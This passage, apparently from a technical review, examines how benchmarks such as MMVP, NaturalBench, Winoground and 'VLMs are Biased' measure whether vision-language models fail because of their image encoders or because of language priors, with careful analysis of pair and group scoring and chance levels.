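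If an encoder gave the same output for two pictures, nothing later in the system could recover the difference. The model would choose a particular option with the same probability p both times, so its chance of getting both right would be p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. This is not a strict limit for MMVP, because the outputs for its pairs are similar but not identical. But a model that reliably scores above 25% must be getting some information about the difference from its encoder.

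This also suggests how an encoder could cause a visual hallucination. Suppose a butterfly's wings are closed, but the encoder's output is almost the same as for open wings. The language model may answer with whichever position is more common for butterflies. If it then explains its answer, it may describe spread wings that are not in the picture. Tong and colleagues show wrong answers by GPT-4V with invented explanations of this kind.

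GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine visual patterns:

- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity and count
- position and relation to other things
- colour and appearance
- structure and physical characteristics
- text
- viewpoint and perspective

The second pattern is the closest to asking about a clock on a bare wall. Several of the others concern attributes.

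### Results in 2023 and 2024

Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly on average, which means they got at least 91.4% of the pairs right. GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs right, more than 50 points lower. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

The original LLaVA got about 6% of the pairs right, perhaps more because it tended to repeat one answer than because its vision was poor. In the same study, it scored 50% on POPE, the score a model would get by always answering "yes".

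Tong and colleagues tested whether the question format caused the errors. GPT-4V scored 40.3% when they swapped the two options and 37.3% when they labelled the options with numbers instead of letters. They conclude that the errors come from the vision encoder, not the language model. The test rules out a strong preference for the first option or the letter "a", but the results fit a language prior equally well. A language model biased towards describing butterflies' wings as open would choose "open" in either position.

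### Do the encoder's weaknesses carry over?

Tong and colleagues also tested CLIP directly with a second set, MMVP-VLM, which has 15 pairs for each pattern. For each pair, a model has to match two pictures with two short descriptions. The original CLIP got 19.3% of the pairs right, and the best of the newer, mostly larger models of the same type got 39.3%. Larger models and more training data clearly helped with only two patterns, colour and state. On the presence of specific features, no model scored above 26.7%.

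If vision-language models inherit CLIP's weaknesses, they should do worst on the patterns that are hardest for CLIP. Across the nine patterns, CLIP's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with those of LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 with those of InstructBLIP, both of which use CLIP as their encoder. The correlation with GPT-4V's scores was only 0.31.

Nine patterns are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.93 for InstructBLIP and from −0.45 to 0.81 for GPT-4V, so the two correlations may not differ. Some patterns could also be hard for any model, whatever its encoder. Google's Bard, whose encoder was not public, had a correlation of 0.79, higher than InstructBLIP's.

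Changing the encoder is a more direct test. Tong and colleagues first blended CLIP's and DINOv2's outputs and passed the result to LLaVA's language model. Pair accuracy rose from 5.5% with CLIP alone to 18.7% with a blend that was three quarters DINOv2, but LLaVA became worse at following instructions. Since 18.7% is still below chance, the gain could come partly from LLaVA repeating the same answer less often.

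They then gave the language model patches from both CLIP and DINOv2, alternating between the two. This raised LLaVA-1.5's MMVP score from 24.7% to 31.3%, or ten more pairs, with little loss in its ability to follow instructions. Its accuracy on POPE rose only from 85.9% to 86.7%. The added features therefore helped somewhat with the differences that CLIP tends to miss, but hardly reduced the number of invented objects.

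### More detail from the same encoder

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, dispute that CLIP loses the details. Tong and colleagues call it an "erroneous agreement" when CLIP gives similar vectors to different pictures, but they measured this on the single vector that summarises the whole picture. LLaVA-1.5's language model instead receives 576 vectors, one for each patch, which may differ even if the summary vectors are nearly the same.

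Two pictures' vectors can also have a high cosine similarity and still differ in a way that a later layer can use. Suppose the vectors are c + d and c − d, where c is the part they share and d is perpendicular to c and 16% as long. Their cosine similarity is (1 − 0.16²)/(1 + 0.16²), or 0.95. A later layer that responds only to the direction of d would still receive opposite values for the two pictures.

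One could object that the CLIP similarities used to select MMVP's pairs may be unreliable, because CLIP never learned to compare images with each other. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, found that the measures used to show such a flaw give similar results for DINO, which learned from images alone. This weakens the objection, but it doesn't show that CLIP's embeddings of two images with a similarity of 0.95 contain nothing that distinguishes them.

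Li, Koh and Du compared CLIP with three vision-language models whose developers had kept CLIP's weights unchanged. They rewrote MMVP's questions as captions, corrected some wrong labels and asked whether each caption fits each picture. For every caption, they checked which of the two pictures gave the higher probability of "yes". These are the resulting pair accuracies:

| Model | MMVP | MMVP-VLM |
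|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 14.0% | 20.7% |
| Phi-3-V-3.8B | 30.7% | 31.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.0% | 49.6% |
| LLaMA-3-V-8B | 50.0% | 49.6% |

LLaMA-3-V's 50% would be very unlikely if CLIP's output contained nothing about the differences between the pictures, but it doesn't show that all the details are there. If LLaMA-3-V could tell the pictures apart in some pairs and guessed in the rest, with a 1/4 chance of getting each guessed pair right, then it could tell them apart in about a third of the pairs, because 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2. The same calculation gives about 15% for LLaVA-1.5. In the remaining pairs, CLIP may lose the detail, or the language model may fail to use it.

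The scoring also makes the task easier than ordinary answering. A model can answer "yes" for both pictures and still get credit if the "yes" is slightly more probable for the right one. The results therefore measure whether the difference between the pictures affects the model's probabilities, even when it doesn't change the answer. This may partly explain why LLaVA-1.5 scores 36.0% here and 24.7% in the original study, which used a larger version of the model.

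Li, Koh and Du looked for the source of the advantage with What'sUp, a set of photographs of household objects in different positions. On one set of left/right pairs, CLIP got 1.9% right and LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2%. They then trained two new versions of LLaVA-1.5. The version with all the patches got 68.9% of these pairs right and the version with only the summary vector got 8.7%, so the summary vector lost most of what the patches contain about position.

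Having the question while encoding the picture also helps. A version of LLaVA-1.5 converted to represent each picture by one vector, as CLIP does, got 30.0% of MMVP's pairs right when it received the question with the picture, and 9.3% when it did not. With the question, the model can give more weight to the relevant patches, whereas CLIP has to summarise the picture without it. Kang, Song and Gkioxari (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, also trace part of the problem to CLIP's scoring, and get better results by comparing individual patches with individual words.

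Without changing the encoder, Li, Koh and Du raised LLaVA-1.5's MMVP score by 6 points, about as much as adding DINOv2 did. Their method calculates the probability of each word with and without the picture, and favours the words that the picture makes more likely. Some of the information in CLIP's output was evidently not affecting the answers before.

### Reading the answer directly from the encoder

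In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the encoder's information goes unused in vision-language models. They took existing models with four different encoders, whose weights the developers had kept fixed, and solved six visual tasks both by asking the whole model and by calculating an answer from the encoder's output alone.

In three of the tasks, one picture has a marked point and the other has four, one of which corresponds to it and must be identified. The matching points may be on the same part of two different animals (semantic correspondence), the same spot in a scene under different light (low-level matching) or parts with the same function, such as handles (object affordance). To read the answer from the encoder, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues picked whichever of the four points had the patch most similar to that of the point in the first picture.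 The other tasks are to identify which of two objects is closer to the camera, which of two pictures matches the style of a third, and which picture shows a different object from the rest.

| Task | CLIP, read directly | Whole model with CLIP | Same model, blank image | DINOv2, read directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic correspondence | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% | 53.6% |
| Low-level matching | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% | 81.9% |
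| Depth | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 88.7% |
| Object affordance | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% | 41.1% |
| Art style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 67.5% |
| Different object | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% | 59.8% |

On most tasks, the model with CLIP did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. It also chose each option at about the same rate in both cases, which suggests that the language model's tendencies largely determined the answers.

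The loss seems to happen late in the model. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues could still read the answers from the image patches after the connecting layer and most of the language model, though accuracy sometimes dropped sharply in the last layer. Adding trained vectors to the prompt helped little. On most tasks, training the language model further helped more than giving the encoder or the connecting layer the same training.

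This is strong evidence that these models fail to use information they have. But none of the tasks uses MMVP's pairs, which Tong and colleagues chose because CLIP hardly separates them. The comparison is also somewhat unequal, because the direct method is set up to compare the right patches, while the whole model first has to find the marked points and interpret "corresponds". CLIP's own results are also well below DINOv2's on the point-matching tasks (53.2% against 81.9% on low-level matching), so CLIP may lose visual detail even though the language model fails to use much of what remains.

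Fu, Bonnen and colleagues doubt that adding a stronger encoder will help much, because DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks but did not produce the best whole model on any of them. They accept that some tasks, such as judging three-dimensional shape, still need better encoders.

### Different losses for different details

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked information through the system by training simple classifiers, called probes, on the output of each stage. For identifying dog breeds and bird species, a probe on LLaVA-1.5's encoder was right 92.1% of the time and a probe after the connecting layer was right 88.0% of the time, but the model's own answers were right only 27.3% of the time. For counting up to four objects, the figures were 93.0%, 94.0% and 81.0%.

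They conclude that the encoder does not cause errors in fine-grained recognition and counting. Models may misidentify dog breeds partly because they fail to connect a familiar appearance with its name, as only 0.17% of the examples in LLaVA's later training concern dog breeds. This is a different problem from failing to detect which way a dog is facing.

For spatial arrangement, Chandhok and colleagues found the reverse, with the encoder's probe doing worse than the model's final answers. They take this as support for Tong and colleagues. But if the final answers beat the probe by more than the question alone would allow, the encoder's output must have contained information that the probe missed. Chandhok and colleagues averaged all the patches before training the probe, which removes much of the information about where things are. Li, Koh and Du's results for What'sUp also suggest that the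 patches hold this information, since the patches made the difference there.

Whether a detail has a name may also matter. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) tested how well models match shapes, faces and parts of objects across pictures. It reports that the gap between what a model represents internally and what it answers is much larger when the thing has no obvious name. A language model might therefore retain that a picture shows a butterfly but lose the exact angle of its wings.

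There is still evidence that the encoder causes some errors. In *Beyond Language Priors*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added noise to the pictures, reduced their resolution or used a weaker encoder, which lowered average accuracy on POPE from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2%. A stronger encoder raised it to 86.4%. The drops are weak evidence about the cause of ordinary errors, since damaging the input would harm any system. The 2.2-point gain is better evidence that the encoder caused some of those errors.

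A language model can partly make up for a weaker encoder. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) found this in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* when they limited how much CLIP's patches could draw on each other. A language model can also fail to use good evidence. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised the accuracy of several model families without any training by masking pictures to highlight the regions that the model's deeper layers attend to.

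The experiments show that CLIP's output contains at least some of the details MMVP tests, though it may lack others. MMVP alone can't show how often errors come from the encoder and how often from the language model, because it has no comparison group of similar questions about pictures that CLIP separates well. If models did much better on such a group, the encoder would be the more likely cause of their MMVP errors, and if they did about equally badly, the language model would be.

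### Newer models and the size of the test

In their study of training on edited images, Cui and colleagues report both item and pair accuracy on MMVP for small open models. The last two columns follow from the arithmetic of yes/no pairs, which also applies to two-option questions if the model always chooses one of the options:

| Model | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy | Same answer twice | Both wrong |
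|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 71.3% | 46.7% | 49.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.3% | 56.0% | 42.7% | 1.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.7% | 57.3% | 38.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.0% | 63.3% | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training | 86.7% | 74.7% | 24.0% | 1.3% |

All of these models score well above GPT-4V's 38.7% from 2023. When they fail a pair, they still usually give the same answer for both pictures, and they rarely swap the two correct answers. Qwen2.5-VL has slightly higher item accuracy than InternVL3.5 but slightly lower pair accuracy, because it repeats its answer more often.

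With only 150 pairs, each pair is worth 0.67 points. The standard error of a pair accuracy J is the square root of J(1 − J)/150, which is 3.7 points at 30%. A measured 30% is therefore compatible with a true value from about 23% to 37%, a range that includes the chance level. Neither LLaVA-1.5's original 24.7% nor Phi-3-V's 30.7% can be distinguished from chance.

Differences between models need the same caution. The 1.3-point gap between Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 equals two pairs. Cui and colleagues' training raised Gemma's score by one pair and Qwen3.5-9B's by 17. A gain of 17 pairs is unlikely to be due to chance unless many other pairs also changed from right to wrong. If 27 pairs improved and 10 got worse, for example, the net gain would still be about 2.8 standard errors.

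High MMVP scores have also become weaker evidence about a model's own encoder. Tong and colleagues selected the pairs with one version of CLIP, but the developers of models such as InternVL and Qwen-VL train their encoders further along with the rest of the model. Those encoders may separate MMVP's pairs easily but confuse other pairs. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the search for confusing pairs with the tested model's encoder.

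## Two photographs crossed with two questions (NaturalBench)

MMVP pairs one question with two similar pictures. *NaturalBench* adds a second question with the opposite answers, so every group has four image-question items that the model must answer separately. The design comes from an earlier test that paired each of two pictures with each of two captions.

### Winoground's captions

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models use word order in a caption. Each of its 400 examples has two images and two captions made of the same words, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". A model that only registers which words occur can't tell the captions apart.

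The models of the time gave every combination of a caption C and an image I a number s(C, I) for how well they match. Thrush and colleagues calculated three scores from these numbers:

- The *text score* is the share of examples in which each image gets a higher number with its own caption than with the other: s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁).
- The *image score* is the share in which each caption gets a higher number with its own image: s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀).
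- The *group score* is the share in which all four comparisons are right.

Some later work, including *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022), uses the names "text score" and "image score" the other way round. These are some of the original results, in percentages:

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
| FLAVA (image and text processed together) | 32.25 | 20.50 | 14.25 |
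| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| Random numbers | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |

All the models had group scores below chance. As with yes/no pairs, this suggests a fixed preference rather than guessing. When both photographs came from the same series, with the same people and a similar background, most models got none of the groups right. Thrush and colleagues suggest that the vision encoders could not tell such similar photographs apart, so the models preferred one image or one caption throughout.

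Some of the difficulty has little to do with vision. People got only 41% of the groups right when the captions depended on a subtle reading. For example, all ten workers accepted the caption "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both images. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual or nearly ungrammatical text.

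CLIP-type encoders have improved little on this test. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports group scores of 10.75% and 13.25% for two versions of SigLIP 2, both still below chance. Models that answer in text do better. According to *Test-Time Matching* (2025), GPT-4V had reached 58.75% with elaborate prompting.

### Finding photographs that models confuse

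Experts wrote Winoground's captions by hand. NaturalBench automates most of the work:

1. *Search.* The developers started with Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with captions. They looked for two captioned photographs that both CLIP and another model, BLIP-2, matched incorrectly, meaning that at least one photograph or caption got a higher score with the wrong partner. This gave about 2,000 pairs. People discarded about 800 in which one caption fitted both photographs.
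2. *Questions.* GPT-4 received the two captions and wrote two questions. The first had to have the answer "yes" for the first caption and "no" for the second, and the other question had to have the reverse. With a different prompt, GPT-4 wrote questions with two options, A and B.
3. *Human check.* Two people looked at each photograph with each question and chose one of the two answers or "unanswerable". The developers kept an item only if both people agreed on the correct answer. Otherwise GPT-4 wrote new questions, up to three times.

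The human check matters because GPT-4 had only the captions, and a caption can leave out something that is plainly visible. Human reviewers rejected a question about whether a motorcyclist was wearing a red and white uniform because the answer was "yes" for both photographs.

The developers repeated the procedure with DOCCI, a collection with much longer captions. The English part of NaturalBench has 7,600 items in 1,900 groups. About three quarters are yes/no questions, and the rest are multiple-choice questions with two options. Another 2,400 items are in Chinese and Hindi. The human checking took about 500 hours and cost roughly $7,000.

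The two images in an MMVP pair must have similar CLIP embeddings. NaturalBench's search also uses the captions, so it can pair two photographs because their content is similar, even if they look rather different.

### Four answers and three scores

Suppose one photograph shows a wall with a clock and the other a wall with a calendar. A model gives these answers:

| | Photograph with a clock | Photograph with a calendar |
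|---|---|---|
| Is there a clock on the wall? | Yes (right) | Yes (wrong) |
| Is there a calendar on the wall? | No (right) | Yes (right) |

Three of the four answers are right, so item accuracy is 75%. *Question accuracy*, the benchmark's name for pair accuracy, is the share of questions that the model answers correctly for both photographs. It is 50% here because the model gets the clock question wrong for one photograph. *Image accuracy* is the share of photographs for which the model answers both questions correctly, as in MME's joint score. It is also 50%, because the model invents a clock in the second photograph. *Group accuracy* requires all four answers to be right, so this group scores zero.

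Crossing the photographs and questions penalises several habits that a simple pair can miss. All of the models below get half of the items right:

| How the model answers | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| By the question alone ("yes" to clock, "no" to calendar) | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| By the photograph alone ("yes" for the first, "no" for the second) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
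| At random | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |

The second row shows the weakness of pairing one image with a true and a false claim, as POPE and M²CQA do. A model that relies only on clocks usually being on walls gives two correct answers for the first photograph, but the same answers are wrong for the second.

### The blind test

To measure how much a model can learn from the text of older benchmarks, the developers split each of six benchmarks in half. They trained GPT-3.5 on the questions and answers from one half, without the images, and tested it on the other. GPT-3.5 scored far above chance and on some benchmarks matched LLaVA-1.5, which they had trained with the images.

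MME was one of the six, although it has a "yes" and a "no" question for every image. When it asks whether an artwork exists in the form of a painting, the answer is "yes" 97.5% of the time, and when it asks the same about furniture, the answer is always "no". The answers are balanced for each image but not for each question, so a model can learn them from the wording.

On NaturalBench, the same training did not raise GPT-3.5 above chance, as the design guarantees. As with MMVP's pairs, a model that can't tell the photographs apart answers one question correctly for both at most a quarter of the time. If it answers the two questions independently, it gets all four answers right at most 1/16 of the time, or 6.25%. GPT-3.5 could have exceeded 6.25% only by luck or through a mistake in the construction, such as questions with the same answer for both photographs. The test on the older benchmarks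 is therefore more informative.

Training with the photographs raised group accuracy by about 9 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 10 points for GPT-4o. Some of that gain may come from repeating answers less often rather than from better vision.

### Results

The first four columns of figures come from NaturalBench. The next two follow from the identities for yes/no pairs. The last column shows what group accuracy would be if errors were independent, which is item accuracy to the fourth power. All figures are percentages.

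| | Item | Question | Image | Group | Same answer for both images | Both images wrong | Group, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 | about 5 | about 0 | 90.4 |
| o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 | 25.4 | 1.2 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 | 31.4 | 1.1 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 | 34.4 | 1.2 | 44.3 |
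| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.9 | 61.3 | 64.0 | 36.9 | 37.2 | 1.5 | 40.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 14.8 | 58.6 | 1.8 | 22.5 |

The two calculated entries are approximate because the figures for people are slightly inconsistent. If people get 97.5% of the items right, their question accuracy must be at least 95%, or 94.9% allowing for rounding.

GPT-4o gives the same answer for both photographs in about a third of the pairs, and LLaVA does so in well over half. They hardly ever reverse the two answers, so question accuracy is again close to 2a − 1, where a is item accuracy. This formula gives 63.2% for GPT-4o and 37.8% for LLaVA, compared with the published 64.4% and 39.6%. On these balanced items, question accuracy therefore adds very little to item accuracy.

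The gap between people and models depends mostly on how strictly the score combines the answers. OpenAI's o3 is 11 points behind people on items and 37 points behind on groups. Its group accuracy is almost exactly what it would be if its errors were independent. LLaVA's is nearly 8 points lower than independent errors would give, which is much clearer evidence of a tendency to repeat answers. o3 may also have this tendency, because some groups are harder than others, which raises group accuracy and could hide it.

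Most failed groups contain only one error. GPT-4o averages 0.74 wrong answers per group and fails 60.4% of the groups, an average of 1.22 errors per failed group. So at least 78% of its failed groups must have exactly one wrong answer, like the group with the clock and the calendar. For LLaVA, the same calculation gives at least 54%.

Question accuracy is lower than image accuracy for every model in the table. By the identities, this is because models get both questions wrong for one photograph more often than both photographs wrong for one question (3.2% versus 1.2% for GPT-4o). NaturalBench attributes this to models giving a question the same answer whatever the photograph shows. A model that mistook the calendar for a clock would produce the same pattern.

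These scores don't measure how often a model invents something, because a repeated answer can be either "yes" or "no". Chan and colleagues counted a high share of "yes" answers from the smaller LLaVA-1.5, which indicates that most of its errors come from accepting false claims. NaturalBench has no such count for GPT-4o or o3.

Objects and attributes do not stand out from other subjects either. The developers tagged every item with all the skills it requires, such as recognising an animal, a colour or a direction. GPT-4o's scores for the individual tags range only from 35.1% for world knowledge to 44.2% for food, with 39.0% for colour and 40.7% for size. These scores are labelled question accuracy in the tables, but they are far below GPT-4o's overall question accuracy of 64.4% and are consistent with its group accuracy.

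DeepSeek-VL-7B got 0.6% of the groups right when the questions were in Hindi, and 29.0% after the developers translated them into English. The Hindi score is far below the 6.25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the model mostly repeats one answer when it does not understand the question. GPT-4o scored about 40% in both languages.

### Confusable and random photographs

MMVP has no comparison group of pictures that are easy to tell apart, but NaturalBench does. The developers also paired photographs at random and had GPT-4 write questions from their captions in the same way. These are the group accuracies:

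| | Confusable photographs | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral-7B) | 15.9% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 15.2% | 80.7% |
| InternLM-XC2-7B | 29.0% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o | 38.3% | 72.5% |

LLaVA-NeXT changes its answer when the photographs differ greatly and tends to repeat it when they are similar. Always answering "yes" cannot explain its failures, since a model that did so would also fail the random pairs. A bias towards one answer may have the most effect when the photograph gives weak evidence.

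However, the comparison doesn't isolate visual similarity, because the questions change too. If one caption describes a dog on a beach and the other an office, GPT-4 can simply ask about a dog. Oddly, GPT-4o does best of the four on the confusable photographs and worst on the random ones. Faulty labels among the random questions could be one reason.

The choice of models for the search also affects which models do badly, because photographs that confuse one encoder may be easier for another. BLIP-2, which helped to select the pairs, gets 2.1% or 7.7% of the groups right, depending on the size of its language model. In a matching test that used the confusable Flickr30K photographs and captions and was scored like Winoground, the largest SigLIP encoder got 42.1% of the groups right, and the best of OpenAI's CLIP encoders got 26.2%.

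### Forcing different answers

A model can give the same answer for both photographs and still have received some evidence of the difference. To find out how often this happens, the developers compared the probabilities of the two possible answers, a₀ and a₁, to question q about image i. The model counts as answering a₀ if

P(a₀ | q, i) − P(a₁ | q, i) > τ,

and a₁ otherwise. The threshold τ is normally zero.

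Suppose the question is about the clock, and "yes" is more probable than "no" by 0.8 for the photograph with the clock and by 0.6 for the one with the calendar. With τ at zero, both answers are "yes". With τ at 0.7, the answer is "yes" for the clock photograph and "no" for the calendar photograph, and both are right. The developers set τ separately for each question so that its two answers always differed. They did the same for the two questions about each photograph, and for whole groups they required two answers of each kind.

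| | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 94.0% | 67.0% → 90.5% | 40.5% → 75.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.4% → 92.1% | 58.2% → 87.2% | 28.6% → 67.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 38.6% → 86.2% | 43.5% → 78.6% | 14.4% → 49.7% |
| Guessing | 25% → 50% | 25% → 50% | 6.25% → 16.7% |

The starting values differ slightly from the earlier results because they come from probabilities rather than written answers. The calculated last row is important for interpreting the gains, because once the two answers have to differ, they are either both right or both wrong, and guessing gets both right half of the time.

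GPT-4o ranks the photographs correctly for 94% of the questions, meaning it gives the right answer a higher probability for the photograph where that answer is true. It often does this even when it answers "yes" for both photographs. The difference in probability can be very small, though, as in Li, Koh and Du's scoring of MMVP.

Only part of the 29-point gain comes from removing a bias, because comparing two photographs is also easier than judging each one alone. Signal detection theory can roughly separate the two effects. Ranking two photographs correctly 94% of the time corresponds to a d′ of √2 × z(0.94), or about 2.2. A model with this d′ and the best fixed threshold for each question would get about 86% of single items right and, if its errors were independent, about 75% of pairs. By this estimate, removing the bias accounts for about 10 of GPT-4o's 29 points, and the easier comparison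 accounts for the other 19. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, removing the bias accounts for about 22 of 48 points. The estimate assumes that all questions are equally hard, which they are not.

*Test-Time Matching* changes Winoground's scoring in a similar way. It counts a group as right if the best overall matching of images and captions is correct, instead of requiring each comparison to be right. This also raises results, but guessing now gets half of the groups right because there are only two ways to match two images with two captions.

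A user could not apply this adjustment, because someone who asks whether there is a clock on the wall supplies one photograph and has no second one for which the answer is known to be different. The developers therefore tested two corrections that do not use the pairing, and both had a much smaller effect.

The first was a single threshold for the entire test. Even when set to the value that worked best on the test itself, it raised GPT-4o's group accuracy only from 40.5% to 40.7%, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 14.4% to 16.5%. So GPT-4o has no general leaning towards one answer that a stricter threshold could correct, and any bias it has must vary in direction from question to question.

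The second correction, a no-image control, divided the probability of each answer by the probability the model assigned to it without the photograph. This should have helped GPT-4o if it repeated answers because of a language prior and its probabilities without a photograph measured that prior well. Instead, it lowered GPT-4o's group accuracy to 37.6%, although it raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's from 28.6% to 33.2%. Either GPT-4o's bias toward certain answers is different with a photograph, or its probabilities without one measure its prior poorly.

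### Newer tests and repeated attempts

The newest models in NaturalBench's comparison are from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets fewer than half of NaturalBench's groups right, but both it and o4-mini came close to a perfect score on the spatial test by Hoehing and colleagues. Both models reason step by step before they answer. Models that answered directly performed at chance on that test.

A difference in format may explain part of the contrast. Hoehing and colleagues ask the model to choose between two captions for one photograph, or between two photographs for one caption. The model can compare the two options itself, much as the threshold adjustment does from outside the model. NaturalBench presents one photograph and one question at a time, which is closer to ordinary use. The subjects also differ, since Hoehing and colleagues test only the positions and order of objects.

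The closest evidence for models of late 2026 comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, in which Kelly and colleagues test whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, and 79 families include images. One prompt shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if people would find it easy and at least one of five recent models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the other three prompts in a family change the wording, objects or layout.

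The five best models average 85.8% on whole families, compared with 96% to 98% on single tries. Their whole-family scores range from 80.5% to 92.4%, and according to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest.

Independent errors would explain most of this drop if the strict score required only four right answers, but it may require more. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, says the score requires all four variants to be right across repeated attempts. With four attempts at each variant, a family would need 16 right answers to pass. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, only 61% of the families would pass. The models' errors would then have to be concentrated in a small number of families.

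A single run of NaturalBench cannot separate stable errors from unstable ones, because a model that answers "yes" for both the clock and the calendar might answer differently on the next attempt. Repeating each prompt can separate them. But the variants in a family don't need to have opposite answers, so the strict score doesn't give a same-answer rate.

Errors in visual perception make up 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts include an image. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with these errors than with text. In Rojas's breakdown, 31% of the wrong answers involve a position, direction or path, and 23% involve counting. If these categories do not overlap, all other visual errors, including invented objects and wrong colours, make up at most 19% of the wrong answers.

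## Familiar things with one attribute changed (VLMs are Biased and ContraSense)

NaturalBench questions have only two possible answers, so a wrong answer reveals little about why the model failed. A wrong answer to a question with many possible answers can reveal more. Suppose a picture shows a dog with five legs and a model answers that it has four. The model has stated an attribute that the image contradicts. If it were simply bad at counting, it might just as well have answered "six", but it gave the number that would be right for almost any other dog.

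Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested for such errors in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They took things familiar to models, changed one attribute, usually a count, and asked the models about it.

### How the pictures were made

For the animals, OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known species. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. Vo and colleagues checked the results by hand and kept 23 birds that clearly had three legs and 68 mammals that clearly had five. Image generators also altered the logos of three car brands and two shoe brands, for instance by giving an Adidas shoe a fourth stripe.

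The more abstract pictures were generated by code: flags with one star or stripe added or removed, chessboards with one piece removed or replaced, and game boards with one row or column too many or too few. The test also has optical illusions, edited much like those in HallusionBench, and grids in which one cell breaks the pattern of the others. There are 464 different pictures, each in three sizes.

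The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Vo and colleagues first checked that the models knew the subjects. On 66 unaltered pictures, all five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1) answered every question correctly. On the altered set, their average accuracy was 17.05%. The last column below is calculated, and all figures are percentages:

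| Subject | Correct | Usual value | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12 | 94.14 | 3.7 |
| Logos | 6.13 | 92.99 | 0.9 |
| Flags | 9.25 | 88.92 | 1.8 |
| Chess pieces | 26.25 | 67.92 | 5.8 |
| Game boards | 2.26 | 93.45 | 4.3 |
| Patterned grids | 22.44 | 43.45 | 34.1 |
| Optical illusions | 50.87 | 49.05 | 0.1 |
| Average | 17.05 | 75.70 | 7.3 |

The averages include two subjects that don't fit the design. The illusions have yes/no questions, and half of the illusions are unaltered, which raises the average accuracy. The grids have no familiar value, so "usual" means the number that the surrounding cells suggest. On the other five subjects, the models were right 9.2% of the time and gave the usual value 87.5% of the time. Those answers made up 96% of their errors.

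Vo and colleagues call the share of answers that give the usual value the "bias rate". If a model answers correctly for the original picture, the bias rate is also the same-answer rate, counted directly, and accuracy on the altered picture equals pair accuracy.

### What the wrong number reveals

When the answer is a count, a model's errors can suggest why it failed. If the model counts poorly, its answers should scatter around the true number, whether or not those numbers are usual for the subject. If it relies on a language prior, it should repeatedly give the usual number.

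Changing the count by only one weakens this evidence, because a model that overlooks one of five legs answers "four", just like a model that relies on memory. Removals help to separate the two explanations. If a flag has lost a stripe, a model that overlooks stripes should give a number below the true one, while a model that relies on memory should give a number above it. If half of the altered flags and game boards are removals, the models must have given the usual value for at least 78% of the flag removals and 87% of the board removals, which overlooking things cannot explain.

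*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test. Its 554 pairs of pictures each consist of a generated ordinary image and a version with one count edited. The edit often changes the count by more than one, as with a giraffe that has five heads. The model chooses from four numbers, which for a car with six wheels are four, five, six and seven. A model that miscounted by one would pick five or seven, and only a larger error would lead to four.

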